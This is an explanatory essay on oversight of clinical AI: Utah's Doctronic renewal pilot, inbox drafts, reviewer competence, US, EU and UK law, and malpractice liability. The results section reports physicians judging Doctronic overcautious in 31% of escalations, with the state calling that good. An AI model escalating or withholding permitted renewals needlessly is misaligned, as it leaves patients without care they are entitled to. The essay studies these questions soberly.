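Utah is testing a protocol in which review shrinks over time. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 each through Doctronic, an AI service. The state has agreed not to enforce some licensing rules against the company during the trial, under a programme for testing new technology. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

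A patient proves who he is and photographs his pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic compares the photo with pharmacies' dispensing records, held by the Surescripts network. It then asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, what side effects he has and what else he takes. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose. It must pass the case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is too complex, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

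Human review takes place in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, also afterwards.

Accounts of the review requirements differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the first threshold as 250 patients, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. If those classes are the nine groups in the agreement's drug list, physicians would check up to 2,250 renewals before release. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, whereas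 the agreement requires review of every case.

#### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare also reports results for the first five months, when physicians reviewed every renewal in advance. Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which then went to a second physician. In total, the first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

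Doctronic has publicly quoted the 97% as its rate of agreement with doctors, but the 91% is the better figure. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so this step could raise the rate but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and were reviewing decisions the AI had already made, so some of their agreement may be automation bias.

The remaining 9% matters more in the later phases. At present, a physician who wants more information can hold up the renewal. In the second phase, the patient may already have the tablets before anyone asks for more information. If the second physicians were right, most of these renewals would be harmless. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements mostly involved mild risks.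 The state has started an independent evaluation, which should be more informative than the company's figures.

When Doctronic declined to renew and escalated the case, physicians thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time. The State of Utah's presentation describes overcaution as good, while one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Fewer escalations would save physicians' time but remove some of the protection that remains once physicians stop checking every case.

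The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which draws on a report by the Utah broadcaster KUER. That is at most about a quarter, whereas the AI recommended renewal for 72% in the early results. The two figures may measure different things, because a request can also fail if the patient gives up, cannot prove their identity or takes a drug that isn't on the list.

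#### The dispute over the programme

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the programme only after it was running. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone should reconsider the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug is still working. Without these checks, a patient might stay on the wrong treatment for years. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) adds that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

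The state refused to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase. That answers the worry about patients in the first phase, but the programme is meant to move beyond that phase.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) offers a better defence by comparing Doctronic with the way renewals usually happen. A covering doctor often approves them from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. So the careful reassessment that the board describes may be less common than it should be. The memorandum also concedes the board's strongest point, that a pharmacy record shows what a patient collected but not the patient's kidney function or blood pressure. These matter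 most for the long-term conditions that Doctronic handles.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about what Doctronic should be compared with. The board's concern is serious if Doctronic replaces a doctor who knows the patient, but it could easily be an improvement if the alternative is someone quickly approving requests in a queue, or the patient running out of tablets. The published agreement figures can't settle this because they don't show what would have happened to the same patients without Doctronic.

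The state has since created a working group with the board and removed some drugs from the list. It has also approved three more AI programmes, one of which has a clearer test for reducing review. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams. Two physicians review each prescription at first. Before reducing that review, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians and must have missed no "hard stops", meaning patients who should not receive the drug. Doctronic's agreement lists similar measures but gives no pass mark for any.

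Nolla's rule is good because it doesn't count all errors equally. An app could reach 95% agreement while making one dangerous mistake in a hundred, and the rule's second condition would stop it from advancing. But the first phase covers only 100 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). A danger that affects one patient in 500 would probably not appear in a group that small. A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews.

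Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. Doctronic's agreement likewise protects clinicians from some licensing penalties when they are involved in a renewal only as the named prescriber. Once only a sample of prescriptions is reviewed, most will carry the name of a clinician who never looked at them. The nurse in the rural clinic, by contrast, reads what she signs, although she cannot judge it.

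### Drafts in the message inbox

The most common protocol is also the loosest. A patient writes to the clinic through its website, and software drafts a reply from the message and parts of the patient's record. Whoever opens the message can start from the draft or write a new reply, which goes out under that person's name. In many clinics, a nurse opens the message first.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) reports a Stanford study of 162 clinicians, including doctors, nurses and clinical pharmacists, who were given such drafts. On average, they used the draft for 20% of replies. They felt less burdened and less exhausted, but spent no less time on messages. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that physicians at UC San Diego Health who received drafts spent about 22% longer reading and no less time replying.

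Neither study measured how many wrong drafts each profession caught, which a clinic would need to know before deciding who should review what. The physicians in Biro's experiment missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts, and nurses would probably not do better on the same questions. But a pharmacist might well catch a dosing error that most doctors would miss.

Under the inbox protocol, the same warfarin draft gets an expert review if the pharmacist opens it and a non-expert review if the nurse does. A clinic could fix this cheaply by sorting messages before anyone sees a draft, so that questions about doses go to a pharmacist, new symptoms go to a nurse or doctor, and appointments go to the front desk. The order matters because a nurse who sees the question without a draft has to consider whether she can answer it.

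### Matching the reviewer to the risk

Sorting messages is a simple way to match a reviewer's qualifications to the risk. One published scheme that does part of this comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. It grades medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the output determines their care. The grades identify which outputs need the most attention, but not who is qualified to review them.

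British guidance on physician associates, the UK equivalent of physician assistants, separates conditions that they should be able to diagnose or manage alone from those that they should not. Vedadi and colleagues used this list to choose an equal number of scenarios of each kind. A clinic could use a similar list to decide which drafts a nurse may approve, but the list would need to be more detailed, because a nurse might be allowed to approve drafts about atrial fibrillation but not a change in warfarin dose.

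The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum has the most detailed rules, and it proposes extra safeguards for risky drugs. Doctronic would have to ask patients on apixaban or rivaroxaban, two newer blood thinners, about signs of bleeding, possible symptoms of bleeding in the brain, recent or planned procedures, and new medicines that interact with theirs. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need a physician's visit after about 90 days, further reviews twice a year, and current laboratory results on file. For flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, the office recommends removal from the list instead of extra questions.

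Zhang and colleagues' software uses a similar rule. It marks a case as urgent, regardless of the model's output, if the patient misses an essential check, such as a daily blood pressure reading for someone with hypertension.

Rules that require escalation based on facts the reviewer can check suit a non-expert better than an instruction to escalate when in doubt. A nurse who doesn't know that an antibiotic affects warfarin will have no doubt, so she won't escalate. But she can see whether the patient has started a new medicine, and a rule can tell her to escalate if so. An expert can put the clinical knowledge into the rule once, without being present for each case.

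A fixed rule also has drawbacks. It catches only the problems its author thought of, and it produces false alarms, because many new medicines don't affect warfarin. A clinic can accept many false alarms about blood thinners, where a mistake can kill, but if its rules are equally strict for every drug, its doctor may stop answering the reviewer's calls.

### The protocols side by side

| Protocol | Who reviews | When | Share of cases | What triggers escalation | Who signs |
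|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-signature of a student's order | Licensed doctor | Before it takes effect | All | The doctor's own judgement | Student and doctor |
| Chart review of nurse practitioners (Tennessee) | Supervising physician | Afterwards | At least 20%, plus listed cases | Controlled drugs, care outside the protocol | Nurse practitioner; physician on reviewed charts |
| Cervical smears | Supervisor or experienced cytotechnologist; doctor for abnormal slides | Before the result goes out | At least 10% of negatives, all abnormal slides | Any abnormal or reactive cells | Cytotechnologist for negatives, doctor for the rest |
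| Guardrailed AMIE | Experienced primary care physician | After the interview, before any advice | All | The physician finds the information inadequate | Overseeing physician |
| Doctronic, first phase | Utah-licensed physician | Before the pharmacy receives it | All | Conflicting or complex information; patient's or pharmacist's request | Named prescriber |
| Doctronic, third phase | Utah-licensed physician | Afterwards | 5–10% a month | The same | Named prescriber, who may not have seen it |
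| Chronic disease reports (Zhang and colleagues) | Physician | Before the patient receives it | All | Worrying trends or a missed essential check | Reviewing physician |
| Inbox drafts | Whoever opens the message | Before sending | All | The reviewer's own doubt | Whoever sends it |

Reviewing every case doesn't guarantee quality. The inbox protocol covers every draft, but it may well be the weakest for a non-expert because it relies entirely on her noticing that something is wrong. The smear protocol involves rechecking only a tenth of the negatives, but under it the less expert person does a task she has trained for and doesn't have to interpret what she finds.

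Review after release suits a non-expert badly. A doctor who discovers a wrong prescription renewal a week later, after the patient has taken seven doses, can still phone the patient and correct it, but a nurse who missed the error the first time would probably miss it again.

### The warfarin case under two protocols

Suppose the clinic adopts the AMIE protocol, with its doctor as the overseer. The 72-year-old man answers the model's questions in the waiting room and, when asked about his medicines, mentions the antibiotic he started yesterday. The model tells him a doctor will be in touch. Its note lists warfarin 5 mg and sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim in the subjective section and the last INR of 2.4 in the objective section. The plan still contains the original mistake of continuing 5 mg and repeating the test in four weeks.

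The doctor doesn't have to be free right away, which suits someone who answers the phone when he can. People usually take warfarin once a day, often in the evening, so he has a few hours. He opens the case between patients, sees the antibiotic, reduces the warfarin dose, brings the blood test forward to later that week and releases the message. He might also miss the problem, as experienced physicians often did in the experiments, but he is at least able to recognise it.

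If the clinic makes the nurse the overseer instead, she can compare the sections and notice that the plan doesn't mention one of the medicines listed above it. She then has to choose between releasing the message and following up with the patient. Following up is safer, but the patient has already given all the information he has. She needs to consult the doctor, but the protocol doesn't provide for that.

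Under Utah's protocol, by contrast, the system wouldn't produce a draft in this case, because warfarin isn't among the 192 drugs on Doctronic's list and the system isn't allowed to change doses anyway. That suits a non-expert reviewer, since nobody asks her to approve anything, but it leaves the man without the dose he needs.

The clinic could ask the screening questions that Utah proposes for apixaban of every patient on warfarin before the model drafts anything, but it would have to change the question about interacting medicines. The memorandum's examples are aspirin and anti-inflammatory painkillers, and a nurse who took these as the full list would answer "no" for a man on an antibiotic. If the question were "Has he started or stopped any medicine in the past two weeks?", the nurse would answer "yes" and the case would go straight to the doctor. A check of pharmacy records, like the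 one Doctronic makes, might reveal the antibiotic even if another clinic prescribed it and he forgot to mention it.

The nurse can do all of this without knowing the right dose, and she never sees a polished draft recommending 5 mg. But the rule works only if somebody answers, so the clinic would have to name a second person, perhaps a pharmacist at the nearest hospital, and set a time when the nurse should stop waiting for the doctor and call them. Otherwise she could follow the protocol correctly and still have no dose for the man when his next tablet is due that evening.

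## Whom does the law allow to review a model's clinical advice?

Device regulators, state legislatures and professional bodies have rules that depend on who reads a model's output, so a clinic drawing up a review protocol can't always choose its reviewers freely. Some rules require a licence, which shows that a person has qualified for a profession, while others require competence in the matter at hand. The nurse in the rural clinic has a licence, but most of the rules don't require anyone to check whether she can judge a warfarin dose.

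### The independent-review test in US device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. Developers may need the FDA's permission before they sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided that it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
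- It displays or analyses medical information, for example a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently. The developer must not intend her to rely primarily on the recommendation when she decides about a patient.

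Under the last condition, Congress leaves the checking to a professional if she can review the advice herself. Otherwise, the software stays under the FDA's oversight.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation of the law. To meet the last condition, a developer should name the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and explain in plain language how the algorithm works and how well it did in testing. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the output. The FDA has still not defined which decisions are urgent enough to be excluded, as the law firm Covington noted in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical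 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether a decision about a warfarin tablet due this evening would count as urgent.

A tool that only warned the nurse about the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic could easily be exempt, because the FDA includes drug-interaction alerts among its examples. But the draft recommends a single dose. The FDA normally treats a specific treatment instruction as a device function, though it doesn't intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. For this man, several doses between 2.5 and 3.75 mg might be appropriate, so a cautious developer would make the software list more than one. The nurse would then have to choose from the list, which takes at least as much expertise as approving a single dose.

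#### Who counts as a professional

The FDA defines a health care professional as anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide care. Its list includes licensed practical nurses, social workers and technologists as well as physicians.

The FDA's guidance includes an example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure. The FDA expects the intended user to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the list. But the intended user is the one the developer has in mind, who may not be the person using it. For example, a developer could design a dosing tool for anticoagulation pharmacists, and a clinic without a pharmacist could give it to a nurse.

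The FDA's advice to developers mainly addresses two obstacles to review, missing information and lack of time. A non-expert may have enough time and all the information and still not know how to interpret it. Physicians who used the dermatology assistant CORA could read the passages behind its answers, but they still often judged that a passage supported a wrong answer.

Some language models may not pass the test anyway. The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which fails because the professional can't tell which information it used, whether its results would apply to other patients, or which variables mattered most. The developer of a general-purpose model could find it hard to supply all of this, and the reasons a model states are not always the ones that produced its answer.

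#### Software for patients and carers

The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or carers, because the statute mentions only health care professionals. The FDA considers such software a device, however well it explains its recommendations. One example is an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal. The exemption is presumably limited to professionals because a chance to review the advice protects a patient only if the reader has professional judgement to apply. Device status doesn't necessarily keep an app off the market, since the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software.

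Software that gives the same advice about warfarin could therefore count as a device when the 72-year-old man reads the advice at home, but be exempt when the nurse reads it at the clinic. This distinction is sensible on average, because most nurses know more about medicines than most patients do. It is less sensible for this question, because a man who has taken warfarin for ten years may remember a pharmacist's warning about antibiotics that the nurse has never heard.

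#### A possible new framework

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, so the January guidance still applies. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

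According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is asking whether AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, need extra oversight because they leave fewer opportunities for human review. An agent could message the man, update his chart and book his next blood test before the nurse had read anything.

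### California: messages, insurance and clinical care

State laws deal more directly with the reviewer. Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to a patient about his health must tell him so and explain how to reach a person. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. Any licence or certificate under the state's code for the healing professions is enough, so an optometrist could review a message about warfarin. The law sets no test of competence and doesn't define a proper review.

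The exemption usefully gives clinics a reason to have somebody read the drafts, but a poor review can leave the patient with less protection than no review. If nobody reads the warfarin message, the man learns from a notice that software wrote it and whom he can call. If the nurse skims and approves it, the clinic may leave out the notice. Under this law, a clinic could have omitted the notice from every wrong draft that the physicians in Biro's experiment missed. A clinic can still include the notice, and has good reason to when the reviewer isn't an expert.

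California sets a higher standard for insurers. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) lets an insurer use AI when considering whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the AI may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", must make that decision. California already used this wording for human reviewers, and the bill extends it to AI. On the most natural reading, the competence requirement applies to nurses and pharmacists but not to physicians, so a dermatologist could deny a heart operation as medically unnecessary.

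The law also restricts only who may refuse or change a request, so other staff can approve one. That makes sense in insurance, where approval gives the patient what her own doctor asked for. With the warfarin draft, approval is the riskier choice because it could cause a bleed, while rejection would only require a phone call. A clinic that borrowed this standard would need to apply it to approvals.

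SB 1120 has two other features that would help in a clinic. An insurer that needs an expert reviewer can miss its usual deadline if it tells the patient and the doctor which expert it will consult and when to expect a decision. The review screen in the AMIE trial had no such option. An insurer that refuses a request must also give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

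#### AB 1979

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's newest law on AI in clinical care, AB 1979, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), applies whenever AI informs a patient's care. Hospitals and clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider, "acting within their scope of practice", can still exercise independent professional judgement. They may not use AI to perform a licensed clinical function independently or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

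Earlier versions of AB 1979 were stricter, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). The bill once required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision based on AI. Legislators changed this to require that the professional retain the *ability* to exercise it. They later dropped a rule that no clinical decision could rest solely on the software's output.

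The nurse can reject the draft, so in one sense she retains the ability to judge independently. But someone who can't work out a warfarin dose arguably has no such ability to retain, in which case the law would require competence after all. No court has ruled on this, since the law isn't yet in force. The bill's author, Mia Bonta, knew that review can fail. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes her citing a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased model.

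"Scope of practice" means the tasks that a licence permits. In the United States, a registered nurse can generally change a warfarin dose only on a prescriber's order or under a written protocol. If the draft had recommended 3 mg, that rule would probably have led her to consult the doctor. But the draft recommends no change, and she may not need an order to leave a prescription as it is. Scope of practice is therefore a weak safeguard against this mistake, because it restricts actions more than omissions.

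The ban on directing unlicensed staff is much firmer. A receptionist who told the man to stay on 5 mg because the software recommended it would probably put the clinic in breach. The rule could also block California projects like those in Rwanda, where a model guides community health workers, if the state requires a licence for that work. Blocking such projects is easier to defend in a state with many doctors than in a district with none.

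### Texas, Illinois and the therapy laws

Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows a practitioner to use AI for recommendations on diagnosis or treatment if she acts within the scope of her licence. She must review every record the AI creates, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell her patients that she uses AI. Unlike California, Texas requires her to tell them even when she has reviewed what the AI produced.

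The Texas duty to review concerns records, and a record can be accurate even when the decision in it is wrong. A note that correctly lists the man's medicines and states that he will continue on 5 mg might count as an accurate record even if that decision is wrong. Like AB 1979, the Texas law requires the practitioner to hold a licence and act within its scope, but it doesn't separately test whether the practitioner understands the recommendation.

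Illinois has a law on AI in therapy, also from 2025. A therapist may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapy. A professional licensed to provide therapy must review and approve any treatment plan the AI produces, so the law comes closer than AB 3030 to requiring relevant expertise. But a therapist who mainly treats anxious adults could still approve a plan for a child with an eating disorder.

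National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) lists Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont as states that require a qualified professional to provide psychotherapy. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI, so the patient may be the only person who reviews the advice.

California nearly joined the stricter states with SB 903, which would have banned companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots and limited how far clinicians could rely on AI. Opponents argued it would make clinicians sign off on even routine AI activity. Governor Newsom vetoed it as too broad but invited a narrower version. He signed SB 503, a bill in the same group that requires developers and deployers of clinical decision support to reduce bias and document their work, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026).

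### The European Union: competence, training and authority

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override it.

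The nurse needs authority and support as much as training. A hospital that made her responsible for the draft but gave her no way to delay the dose or reach a doctor would struggle to show that it had complied with the law.

The Act doesn't define competence, which could mean knowledge of either the AI or the medicine. The preamble emphasises "AI literacy", an understanding of how such systems work and fail. The nurse could acquire that on a short course and still not know that the antibiotic matters. But under the Act, she should also be able to interpret the output correctly, and she probably couldn't do that for a warfarin dose without knowing something about warfarin. Requiring both kinds of knowledge fits the Act's purpose better, though a hospital short of pharmacists would have reason to prefer a reading that requires only AI literacy.

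These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, which includes most software that informs treatment decisions. The Act also lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency as high-risk. A general chatbot whose developer doesn't offer it for medical use would usually fall outside both groups, even if a nurse consults it about a patient.

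In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone the Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission had also proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements and regulating their AI through the device rules instead. If legislators accept that proposal, the competence requirement in its present form may never apply to many clinical tools.

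### The United Kingdom: clinicians judge their own limits

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its rules on reviewers come mainly from professional codes and National Health Service (NHS) guidance. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's code requires nurses to recognise the limits of their competence and to ask a suitably qualified colleague for help with anything beyond them. The General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* has a similar rule for doctors. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which turn a consultation into notes, clinicians should check the output before relying on it.

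Neither professional code was written for AI, but both apply to the warfarin draft. A nurse who knows that she can't judge the dose shouldn't approve it, whatever her job title. This standard probably suits a non-expert best, because it depends on the question and includes a duty to escalate. Its weakness is that the nurse has to apply it to herself, and if she doesn't know about the interaction, she may honestly believe that the draft is within her competence.

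NHS organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer when they introduce health software. The officer must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. However, the officer assesses the system as a whole and doesn't review each piece of advice. An officer who knew that nurses would approve warfarin doses could insist on an escalation rule before the software went live.

### A licence is easier to check than fitness to review

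Applied to the warfarin draft, these rules give the nurse very different answers:

| Rule | What the reviewer needs | Could the nurse approve the warfarin draft? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | A licence, registration or certificate; the developer assumes suitable training | Yes, if the developer intended the software for nurses |
| California AB 3030 | Any health care licence or certificate | Yes, and the clinic may then omit the AI notice |
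| California SB 1120 | A physician's licence, or another licence and competence in the issue | It covers only insurers, but its standard for nurses would exclude her |
| California AB 1979, from January 2027 | A licence, and a task within its scope | Perhaps, because the draft leaves the dose unchanged |
| Texas SB 1188 | A licence, and a task within its scope | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | Competence, training and authority | Probably not, if competence includes clinical knowledge |
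| UK professional codes | Competence, as the clinician judges it | No, if she recognises her limits |

The Illinois law isn't in the table because it covers only therapy.

Legislators have decent reasons to rely on licences. Anyone can check a licence in a public register, and the Medical Board of California advises patients to do so before receiving care, so a clinic can know in advance whether it is complying. If the law required competence instead, the clinic might find out only after a patient was harmed, when the right answer would look more obvious than it had at the time. A licence also makes the nurse answerable to a board that can revoke it.

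No register records whether a particular nurse can judge a particular model's advice about warfarin and an antibiotic. She may have qualified twenty years before anyone used a language model in a clinic. Her licence shows that she was fit to do a nurse's work, which may never have included checking someone else's dose calculations. How well she reviews may also vary from one draft to the next.

Fitness to review can be measured, and US rules on cervical smears already tie each cytotechnologist's workload to their accuracy. This is practical because the slides resemble one another and a second reader can check them. Drafts about warfarin are probably similar enough for a clinic to test its nurses by planting errors in them. Testing nurses on a general inbox would be much harder because it contains hundreds of kinds of question. None of the rules in the table requires a clinic to measure what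 share of errors a reviewer catches.

The FDA may require evidence of competence for the software before any is required of the person reviewing its advice. Its discussion paper describes a possible "competency assessment" for generative AI devices, loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. A device would have to do well on benchmarks and then in clinical use. If the FDA adopts the idea, a model that recommends warfarin doses might have to pass a test on warfarin dosing, while the nurse who approves its recommendations would still need only a nursing licence.

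## Who is liable when a reviewed error harms a patient?

The nurse's licence may allow her to approve the warfarin draft, but it won't protect her or the clinic from a lawsuit. Suppose she approves it, the man stays on 5 mg, and six days later he has a brain bleed. He survives but can no longer live alone, and he wants compensation.

### What the patient has to prove

His most obvious claim is for negligence. The test is much the same in the United States and Germany, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), and many other countries use something similar. He would have to prove four things:

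1. The nurse owed him a duty of care. A clinician treating a patient almost always does, so the parties seldom argue about it.
2. She breached that duty by falling below the standard of care.
3. The breach caused his injury, which usually means that he would probably have escaped it if she had taken proper care.
4. He suffered harm that the law compensates, such as a disabling injury.

He would therefore have no claim if she took every reasonable precaution and he bled anyway.

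The reviewer's expertise matters most at the second step, where the court asks what a reasonable practitioner of the same kind would have done in the circumstances. Judges used to rely mainly on what such practitioners usually did, but many now ask more directly what was reasonable. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US judges, moved in the same direction in May 2024, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025). So a clinic could lose the case even if every other rural clinic in the state approved drafts the same way.

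Courts normally compare a nurse with other nurses, not with haematologists. The man's lawyers would probably call an experienced nurse to say what a competent nurse would have done with the draft. They would struggle to show that the nurse who reviewed it should have known the right dose, but could more easily show that she should have noticed a new antibiotic and looked it up or phoned the doctor.

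The comparison changes if she takes on work beyond her competence. A court may then judge her by the standard of someone qualified to do it, or treat her decision to attempt it as the negligent act. The English case *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* is a useful example because it involved a reviewer. A junior doctor looking after a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, which made the baby's oxygen readings misleading. He asked a more senior doctor to check it, and the senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that inexperience was no excuse, because the standard depends on the post and not on the person in it. But the junior had met that standard by asking for a check, whereas the senior doctor had been negligent. (The family still had not won. In 1988 the House of Lords ordered a new trial, because the baby's blindness had several possible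 causes and nobody had proved that excess oxygen was the one.)

By the same reasoning, a nurse who passed the warfarin draft to the doctor would probably have met her duty even if he then missed the interaction.

It is less clear whether approving a draft counts as taking on the dosing decision. If the clinic's protocol requires the nurse only to check the patient's name, allergies and list of medicines, she can say she did a nurse's job. If her sign-off is the only step between the model and the patient, she has in effect set the dose. Defining her task narrowly protects her, but the clinic then has to explain who was supposed to judge the dose.

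### Claims against the clinic and the supervising doctor

The man would probably prefer to claim against the clinic, which is likely to have more money and better insurance than the nurse. As her employer, it is generally liable for her negligence at work, a rule called vicarious liability. He would still have to prove that the nurse was negligent. The rule often doesn't apply if the reviewer is an independent contractor, as many American doctors are.

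He could also argue that the clinic itself was negligent. The classic American case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. An 18-year-old had broken his leg playing college football, and a doctor put it in a plaster cast that cut off the circulation. His toes became swollen and dark, and he eventually lost part of the leg. The court upheld the verdict against the hospital because the jury could reasonably have found that the hospital had too few nurses able to recognise the danger, or that it should have required a second opinion. The court also expected nurses who saw the problem to tell the doctor and, if he did nothing, to tell the hospital.

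A similar argument could work against the rural clinic. It gave dosing software to a nurse, had no pharmacist, and named nobody for her to call when the doctor didn't answer. Medical Economics lists testing the tools, training staff and auditing results among a health system's duties. The patient wouldn't have to show that the nurse was at fault, which helps because a non-expert reviewer may have done everything a reasonable nurse could do and still let the error through.

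A doctor who delegates work also has a duty to choose someone competent, give her adequate instructions and supervise her properly, but he isn't automatically liable for her mistakes if the clinic employs her. If he had told the nurse to follow the software on warfarin whenever he was out, that instruction could itself be negligent. If he had told her to call about every new medicine and she had not, he would be much less likely to be liable. But a doctor who owns the clinic may still have to pay damages as her employer.

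### Claims against the developer in the United States

Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker, sometimes without proving that the maker was careless. After Philips recalled millions of breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them could break down, patients sued the company, even though their doctors had recommended the machines.

Unlike crumbling foam, a wrong warfarin dose is an error that a qualified person could have seen. The developer would argue that it sold a tool to professionals and that a professional made the decision. A similar American rule for drugs and devices, the "learned intermediary" doctrine, usually requires a manufacturer to warn the clinician and not the patient. The doctrine depends on the clinician being able to use the warning, so a developer that knew nurses would be approving warfarin doses should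 find it harder to rely on. A court might well decide, though, that a nursing licence is enough for the doctrine to apply.

#### The Alabama heart-screening case

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a May 2023 Alabama Supreme Court judgment reproduced on FindLaw, is about as close as American courts have come to this situation. The software in that case, which was not a language model, compared heart test results with set protocols and labelled each one "normal" or "abnormal".

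Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and he wanted to know whether he had inherited it. The clinic belonged to two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, who used a screening programme licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, which entered them into its software and returned a report.

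The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements as normal. Saylor reviewed the report, and in September a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson. According to his mother, he asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. He collapsed and died 17 days later from hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle. Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died, according to the fuller copy of the judgment on Justia, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.

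His widow sued HeartWise, the two doctors and the clinic for negligence, the clinic vicariously. She also accused HeartWise and the clinic of fraud over the way they had advertised the programme. She did not sue the nurse practitioner. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial. On appeal, the outcome was mixed:

- The negligence claim against the doctors and the clinic could continue, but only because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss it.
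- The fraud claim against HeartWise could continue, because there was evidence that its website had helped to persuade Sampson to go. The fraud claim against the clinic failed.
- The negligence claim against HeartWise failed.

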